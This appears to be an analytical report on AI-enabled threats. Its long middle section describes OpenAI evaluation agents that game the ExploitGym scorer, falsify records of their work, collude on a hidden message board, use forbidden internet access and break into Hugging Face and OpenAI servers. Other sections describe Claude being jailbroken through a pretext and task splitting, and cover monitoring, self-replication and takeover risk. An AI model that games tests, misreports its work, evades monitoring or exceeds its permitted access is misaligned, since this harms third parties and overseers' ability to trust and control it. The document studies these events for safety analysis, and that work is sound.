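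Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first zero-day attack that the group believes criminals developed with AI. It would have let someone who already had a user's password skip the second login check in a popular administration tool. Google warned the tool's maker before the criminals could carry out the mass attack they had planned. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own mistakes probably also hindered them.

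Google infers the role of AI from the attack program, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. This is good circumstantial evidence that AI wrote the program, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw. Still, the tool's programmer had built in a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, and language models are good at finding that kind of flaw. Standard scanning software looks for crashes and unsafe inputs instead.

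Google Threat Intelligence Group also found that most attackers use AI for the same things as everyone else, mainly research and troubleshooting, and that propagandists had made no breakthrough with it. One of the more unusual cases was PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program. A person supplies the goal, and the program sends a description of the phone's screen to one of Google's Gemini models and makes whatever taps and swipes the model chooses.

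### A spying campaign run mostly by Claude

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a much more autonomous operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsored. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

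The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also divided each attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then searched the targets' networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

That figure measures effort, but people still made the important decisions. They chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of data to keep. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Someone who approves a break-in has decided that it will happen, however little time the approval takes. The case therefore fails the actor test, even though people did very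 little of the work.

Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Most of the operators' tools were ordinary security programs that anyone can download. The new part was the software that let Claude run many of them at once. Anthropic calls the campaign the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention.

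Outsiders have little to check that claim against. The published account names no victims and gives no technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, that other investigators could look for in their own records. It also gives no evidence for the link to the Chinese state. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude.

### Attacks with AI in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more evidence of this kind, covering operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. For many of them, it lists addresses and other traces. The table shows six of these operations.

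| Attackers | What they used Claude for | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Running phishing campaigns, sorting stolen data, rebuilding malicious software | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and Europe |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Finding exposed passwords and extracting data | In one theft, more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours |
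| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searching for unknown flaws around the clock | More than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
| One French-speaking political activist | Developing an attack on an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites | At least four websites broken into with that attack |
| A Russian-speaking criminal | Attacking about 30 AI companies in four days | Access keys stolen from one AI vendor, but no access to the unreleased Claude model he wanted |
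| A Chinese app studio | Playing more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps | Conversations with at least 25,000 real people in two weeks |

The dating apps are the clearest example of an amplified threat. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks. A person writing one message a minute for eight hours a day would have written 6,720, so the studio got the output of about 350 such people. This kind of deception was not new, and the studio still hired real people for video calls.

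Anthropic concludes that people no longer need to be sophisticated attackers to carry out sophisticated attacks. Its earlier analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse similarly found that how well users organised AI systems to work together, rather than their technical skill, now separated high-risk from low-risk users. The cases partly support this conclusion, though the attackers were hardly beginners. One of the undergraduates had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

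Security companies usually defend against a malicious program by recognising it and distributing a way to block it, which forces the attacker to build a new one. The Russian-speaking spies may have broken this defence. Their AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's programs, and rebuilt any detected program until the products stopped detecting it.

If defenders need one day to recognise and block each new version, and the attacker then needs two weeks to rebuild the program, it is blocked for 14 days out of every 15. If agents rebuild it in two hours, it is blocked for only two hours out of every 26, or about 8% of the time. Agents can gain this advantage by writing programs much faster than people do, even if the programs are no better. Anthropic says that attackers can outpace defenders this way "at least in theory", and defences that look for suspicious behaviour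 may hold up better than those that look for known files. But if the method works reliably, it passes the defence test for one common defence, using a system well below superintelligence.

None of the attacks used Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. People were already doing all this with weaker systems, and the cases don't show how much more damage they could do with the best ones.

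### Biological research

Anthropic also described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could help make a biological weapon. It did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

1. A platform serving dozens of life scientists asked for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The scientists planned to work at a military research institute. Claude's safety filter blocked the requests, and the platform's developer later routed such requests to other companies' models.
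2. A researcher spent weeks planning and analysing work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on stronger models confined him or her to two weak ones, and Anthropic judged their help mostly clerical.
3. A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter let it through because the project focused on weakening a virus.
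4. A researcher built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new ones, with the stated aim of developing medicines.
5. A researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

Observers disagree about how alarming this is. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, was more cautious, calling the situation "incredibly nuanced", according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about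 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

These users were working scientists, so the cases concern uplift to experts, which a laboratory trial with novices cannot measure. But the cases don't measure that uplift well, because nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without Claude. Writing a grant application faster helps somewhat, but much of the difficulty is in the laboratory work. None of the five cases has passed any of the four tests so far.

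### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without any person intending it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to 12 May. During training that day, an agent left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking whether other agents had a missing file. OpenAI had provided the store so that agents could install programs, but the agents also used it to leave each other messages. Two weeks later, an agent used the store to reach the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed.

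An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July, the agents' heavy use of the store caused an outage, but the managers who handled it didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. Engineers rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed.

The test was ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a program with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret code called a flag. An estimated 30–40% of the programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the new message board.

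Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstruct how OpenAI's agents came to communicate with one another. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help. More than 50 others joined within hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

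The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and concluded in their written reasoning that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they began looking for a way to deceive it. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but give the group useful information.

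On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face passwords left exposed on the internet. The next day, the agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined the attack, and about 700 took part in all. They gained administrator-level control of several groups of servers and took some private data. From 13 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own systems, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

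Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. An OpenAI security alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message in the package store, led to an investigation that connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI made this public on 21 July. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that, by OpenAI's account, the company asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

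### What the agents were trying to do

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They hoped that it held records of other ExploitGym runs that would show this, and Wijk and colleagues think this mattered more to them than stealing answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking up solutions. In both accounts, the agents wanted a passing score and had no particular interest in harming Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

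The attack was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only whether the flag was correct, and many agents had found their flags days earlier. The agents had based a five-day project on the wrong scorer. This fits both sides of the disagreement about whether capable agents fail through determination or incoherence, because the agents pursued one aim persistently but misunderstood their situation and sometimes blocked one another's work.

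Many agents recognised that the attack was unethical or outside their task but joined anyway, while some refused. One agent hesitated because Hugging Face wasn't the target it had been given, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI suspects that the agents cooperated because it had rewarded them during training for working together on shared tasks.

Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that AI systems might collude and leave people out, but Kraus doubted this would be widespread. The incident makes the prediction more plausible, at least for closely related models. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Systems from rival companies might not cooperate so readily.

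It also supports Karnofsky's argument that the number of AI systems can matter as much as their intelligence. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of what the group did, even with much more time.

The agents tried to deceive, but not very well. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The falsifications that investigators found were small, obvious experiments aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at people. The agents mostly did not try to alter their written reasoning, even though it would have given them away. This roughly matches Sam Marks's expectation that systems may attempt deception before they can do it competently. But a false record good enough to fool a scorer could also fool a person who relied on it.

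### OpenAI's new monitoring

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company now requires it for all tool use in training and evaluation by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in GPT-6 Astra's class, it also covers all other tool use. OpenAI has also isolated its test systems more strictly and is training agents to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

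The software alerts human staff. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would have been quick enough in July, when the agents took days to reach Hugging Face's servers, but 700 agents can do 350 hours of work in half an hour. OpenAI wants the software to eventually shut down severe cases by itself.

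When OpenAI replayed the July activity with its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, so the replay may overstate how well they would detect a new attack.

An incident in September was a fairer test of OpenAI's monitoring. A configuration mistake let a model in training onto the live internet. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later, while the training was still running. That is far better than in July, but it is only one case, and OpenAI can count only the escapes it eventually notices.

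People also needed AI to investigate the July attack. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a million tokens is about 750,000 words. Even at a million tokens each, reading them all at 250 words a minute would have taken one person 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. The investigators had six days at OpenAI. They used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

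Wijk and colleagues caught these helpers making errors and uncritically adopting the attackers' point of view. They saw no sign of deliberate lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed it. The incident partly passes the defence test, because people could follow any one step an agent took but couldn't check all of them without trusting another AI system.

### Whether the agents were the attackers

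There is a strong case for treating the incident as a human failure. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, switched off some safeguards, left a route to the internet and didn't run its monitors. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. On this view, the agents were dangerous equipment that OpenAI operated carelessly, and calling them attackers understates the company's responsibility.

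OpenAI's follow-up test gives this view some support. The models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when OpenAI used the same instructions and surrounding software as in the public version of ChatGPT. But even a rare tendency matters among tens of thousands of agents, and in July a single request for help led to a group of 1,200 agents.

Carelessness explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. No human chose the target, planned the attack or approved its steps. OpenAI can be fully responsible for the incident even though its agents were the threat actor, just as an employer may have to pay for damage that an employee does.

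The distinction has practical consequences for potential victims. A security team normally asks who might want to attack its organisation and what they could gain. Money, secrets and revenge are obvious motives, but few teams would have considered a large group of programs trying to find out how somebody else's test was graded. The police cannot deter such programs, though they can put pressure on the company that runs them.

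The agents passed the actor test without being superintelligent, or even reliably competent at their assigned work. OpenAI describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated below Critical for cybersecurity. But the agents found and combined zero-days, which few people can do. The case is good evidence that a new kind of threat actor can appear before superintelligence, but weaker evidence about systems below expert level at hacking.

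### Gaps in the record

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI. They have reasons to make their models look powerful and their safety teams look effective, and only they can see most of what happened. OpenAI chose the period that the METR and Redwood investigators could examine, agreed to only seven questions and could remove non-public information from their findings. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI and stated that, apart from the removals they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But the agreed questions didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR considers such questions essential to a full investigation, which it thinks could take weeks or months.

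The threat reports also can't show how common these attacks are. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and even a complete list would include only the attacks it detected. Its 832 bans imply about 920 accounts used for cyberattacks if it catches 90% of them, or about 8,300 if it catches 10%. Attackers who divide their work among several companies' models, as the chikungunya platform did, are even harder to count, and no AI company can monitor a model that someone runs on private computers.

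Gaps in the record matter most for the treacherous turn. OpenAI's agents left tens of thousands of readable messages, yet for more than two months the people who could have stopped them didn't notice. A system that tried to hide from people, and was good at it, might not appear in the record at all, so the absence of a recorded treacherous turn is only weak evidence that none has happened.

The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests. It also locked away the main model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone would need to run a copy elsewhere. OpenAI's account does not mention any copy of the model leaving its systems. The incident therefore fails the recovery test by a wide margin.

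## Expert forecasts and the evidence that would change them

The record of attacks covers only existing systems, so people have to rely on forecasts for systems well beyond human level. Well-informed forecasters' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, ran an experiment to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) reports the results.

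### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Nine of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, and the other two were experts in the field. The 11 concerned participants were all experts.

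The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
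| AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The debate accounted for little of even this small movement. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had turned their attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between them.

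Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all cognitive work this century, but they disagreed about what would follow. If such AI arrives, the risk is at most about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned, calculated by dividing each group's final risk estimate by its probability of such AI. These figures are rough because the two medians in each calculation may come from different people. The sceptics thought that AI would take longer to get far ahead of people in every relevant domain, that killing everyone would remain difficult even then, and that society would respond better to the danger.

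The groups also started from different assumptions. The concerned participants compared superhuman AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species, which has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. The sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. According to Vox, both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something smarter.

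FRI chose the participants because they disagreed, so neither median represents AI researchers or forecasters in general. Many of the concerned experts were referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed version of the study, but the debate took place three years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

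Surveys reach many more people but give them less time to think. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that the median AI researcher surveyed by AI Impacts sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". His summary may overstate what the researchers meant, because the question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey covered extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Someone who expected people to survive under the rule of machines could also have answered 10%.

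The median estimate in that survey was 5% when the question covered any route from AI to such an outcome, but 10% when it covered only people's inability to control AI. A narrower risk can't be larger than the broader risk that contains it, so the figures are probably rough impressions. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply.

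### Measuring what would change people's minds

FRI asked its participants to look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates, preferably by 2030. It scored each question on how much the answer would be expected to change one person's forecast (value of information) and the disagreement between two people (value of discrimination).

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the first measure with a concerned person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. This person sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event, which would lower the estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average is still 25%:

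0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

Someone who expects the answer to make them less worried on average should already be less worried. The question is valuable because its answer would move the forecast in one direction or the other. It is about 5% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe would happen. At least half of each group had a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as learning that outcome.

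Questions that bring two people closer together are harder to find. Suppose that Ann puts the risk at 25% and Ben at 1%, and both see a 20% chance that researchers will make some alarming discovery. The discovery would raise Ann's estimate to 33% and Ben's to 3%. Without it, Ann would fall to 23% and Ben to 0.5%. The gap between them would be 30 points with the discovery and 22.5 without it, for an average of

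0.20 × 30 + 0.80 × 22.5 = 24 points

That equals their current gap. The result is the same for any other numbers, as long as Ann would stay more worried than Ben whether or not the discovery is made. They can expect to move closer only if they disagree about how likely the discovery is. In an earlier FRI tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term developments in AI, which may be why questions about the years before 2030 did so little to settle their dispute.

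One of the best questions FRI identified was whether METR or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that AI could replicate on its own, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5. A yes would give the sceptics the real demonstration they said was missing, while a no would reassure the concerned group because AI would have progressed for years without developing these abilities.

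Otherwise, mostly different evidence would change each group's forecasts. The most informative questions for the concerned group were about alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many of its abilities would do little to change either group's forecasts. Another informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. FRI thinks this is mostly because peers would have a good reason for changing, but it also means that many similar forecasts from one group aren't independent evidence.

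### Whether AI can copy itself and stay running

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the skills a model would need to replicate itself. In controlled settings, success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI tested parts of the job separately, such as renting computers or copying a model's files, so a model that does well on each part may still fail to complete the whole job. If an escape took four steps and the model had a 60% chance of completing each, it would succeed only 13% of the time. But with ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 75%, provided nobody noticed the failures.

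The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed some of the same skills outside the laboratory. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, Reuters also reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and used it as a message board. Taking over a website is a way of acquiring resources, though the agents still ran on OpenAI's own computers.

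FRI's question is partly answered. The separate abilities are well advanced, but no evaluator appears to have shown one model doing all three things without help, and three years remain. The answer may also depend on what counts as replication. A model that has its own weights and a rented server has an easier task than one that must steal its weights and break into a guarded data centre.

A very capable model needs a lot of specialised hardware, which is expensive and easy to notice. A weaker model whose weights anyone can download would not have to be stolen and could run on much cheaper machines. The first AI system to spread and survive without an owner may therefore be much less capable than the best ones, and such a system would pass the actor test without superhuman intelligence.

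### OpenAI's proposal to limit the gap

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) came close to the common view that AI threats change in kind above human level. It judged the risks of the systems of the time "commensurate with other Internet technologies" but called for special rules for superintelligence, which it expected to be more powerful than any earlier technology. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* instead proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold.

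OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond people's control if it were vastly beyond their understanding. For example, a government might follow an honest system's advice on taxes, defence and medicine for years because the advice kept working. If nobody could tell good advice from bad by then, people would have lost control even though the system had never acted against them.

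OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Before each new token (a word or part of a word) in a text, a language model gives every possible token a probability. Its score depends on the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of ln(p)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

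A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as guessing a coin toss. Lower scores are better. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives OpenAI's own scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November. The middle column below converts them into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

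| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Abilities at this level, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown (a prediction) |

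These small improvements in prediction have large consequences, and Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. This gives some support to both sides of the argument about sudden change, because prediction improves in small steps, but people may still be surprised by what a model can do after the next one.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a safety limit, and Pachocki lists several himself. Laboratories train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare, and OpenAI's figures come from internal code that outsiders can't see. The score also leaves out what a model gains from reasoning step by step. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. In those years OpenAI's models learned to reason at length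 and to work as agents. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of the change from tool to agent, so the "other evaluations" OpenAI wants to use alongside it are very important.

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers object that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief says laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the way OpenAI measured its models may partly explain the shape of its curve, though thezvi doubts this.

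A more basic problem with using perplexity to limit how far AI exceeds people is that no perplexity score corresponds to human-level intelligence. Unlike an IQ test, which compares people with one another, perplexity measures how well a model predicts a body of text. A person's score on the same text would be of little use, because people don't show their intelligence by guessing the next token.

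OpenAI's condition for passing the first threshold is easier to connect to a threat. The company wants the decision to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. This condition is close to the defence test and, like the experiments with weak overseers, depends on the gap between a model and its monitors. OpenAI says its models have already become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Pachocki suggests that developers wait at the first threshold until they reach a definite milestone, such as a successor to the software that reads models' written reasoning.

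Neither OpenAI text sets a first limit or a date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Some critics reject the premise. *AI as Normal Technology* calls the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and argues that drastic measures to control it would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. TVW reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger. Shared limits could add to that danger if the leading companies wrote them to suit themselves. Limits set by an independent body could avoid this, but OpenAI's statement doesn't say who would enforce them.

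### Amodei's case for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons: AI systems have begun to help build their successors, and OpenAI's agents attacked targets outside their task. Amodei thinks more capable agents behaving the same way could do far more damage, and on that basis he warns of a swarm that could take over the internet. He believes even an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

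Amodei doesn't want to stop development. His September essay proposes outside evaluators with nearly as much access as employees have, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation on 30 November. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. That is a fair criticism of any forecast given as a single percentage, including those FRI collected.

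Amodei's most specific proposal is to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor without people. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones, except for safety work. If AI could produce a better successor in 30 days, a company without a waiting period could develop 12 generations in a year. A 60-day wait would reduce that to four, and a 90-day wait to three. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would still allow eight.

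A waiting period gives people time to study a model but doesn't guarantee they will learn enough. Amodei also wants regulators to block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Like OpenAI, he gives no values for the thresholds.

Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check either date, and that Anthropic had told investors in October, before its shares began trading, about a delay of more than a month. The article accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The delay is therefore some evidence that Anthropic takes the danger seriously, but outsiders can't tell how much it gave up.

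Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but calls even the standards Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate". Governments have objected for different reasons. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese side called the idea a "Cold War playbook".

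Since both companies sell AI, their agreement that the danger is growing is weaker evidence than a test that outsiders could repeat. But neither proposal requires AI to exceed people at everything first. OpenAI's first condition concerns monitoring that is already getting harder, and Amodei's reasons include agents that have already gone beyond their assigned tasks.

### Results that would change the assessment

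A result favours one view over another only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose someone thinks threats are equally likely to change in kind or only scale up. If a test result has a 60% chance of occurring under the first view and a 20% chance under the second, seeing it should raise their confidence in a change of kind from 50% to 75%. If the test doesn't produce that result, their confidence should fall to about 33%, so a reassuring result is also evidence, provided the test could have produced a worrying one.

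Some of the results below would count against any change in kind, while others would mainly help show where it occurs.

| Result | View that threats only scale up | View that threats change in kind |
|---|---|---|
| An outside evaluator shows that a model can copy itself to other computers, pay for them and resist shutdown without help | Much weaker, unless hosting companies can easily remove the copies | Stronger, by the actor test; if the model is worse than experts at most work, the change came below human level |
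| By 2030, evaluators have tested much stronger models thoroughly and found none that can do this | Stronger | Weaker, especially for dangers expected soon |
| Monitors catch deliberately planted sabotage equally well in each stronger generation of models | Stronger | Weaker, because the defence still works as the models improve |
| Monitors catch less with each generation, and nobody finds a replacement | Weaker | Stronger, by the defence test; a steady decline would point to the capability gap instead of a line at human level |
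| By September 2027, agents that nobody directed do lasting damage across much of the internet | Much weaker | Stronger, by the actor test; the recovery test depends on whether people can repair the damage |
| September 2027 passes and the best agents still can't do this in realistic tests | Slightly stronger | Amodei's forecast was wrong, but the risk from later systems remains open |
| For several years, defenders with the best models fix flaws faster than attackers can use them | Stronger | Weaker for cyberattacks, where any failure of defence was temporary |
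| A large laboratory trial finds that new models greatly help novices make a known pathogen | Little change, since more people could carry out an old kind of attack | Little change, unless an existing defence stops working |
| A model with a long record of good behaviour turns on its overseers at its first real opportunity | Much weaker | Much stronger, and the first clear case of a treacherous turn |
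| Systems that exceed the best people at most cognitive work operate for years with wide access, and cause only familiar kinds of harm | Much stronger | Much weaker for a change at human level; systems much further ahead would remain untested |
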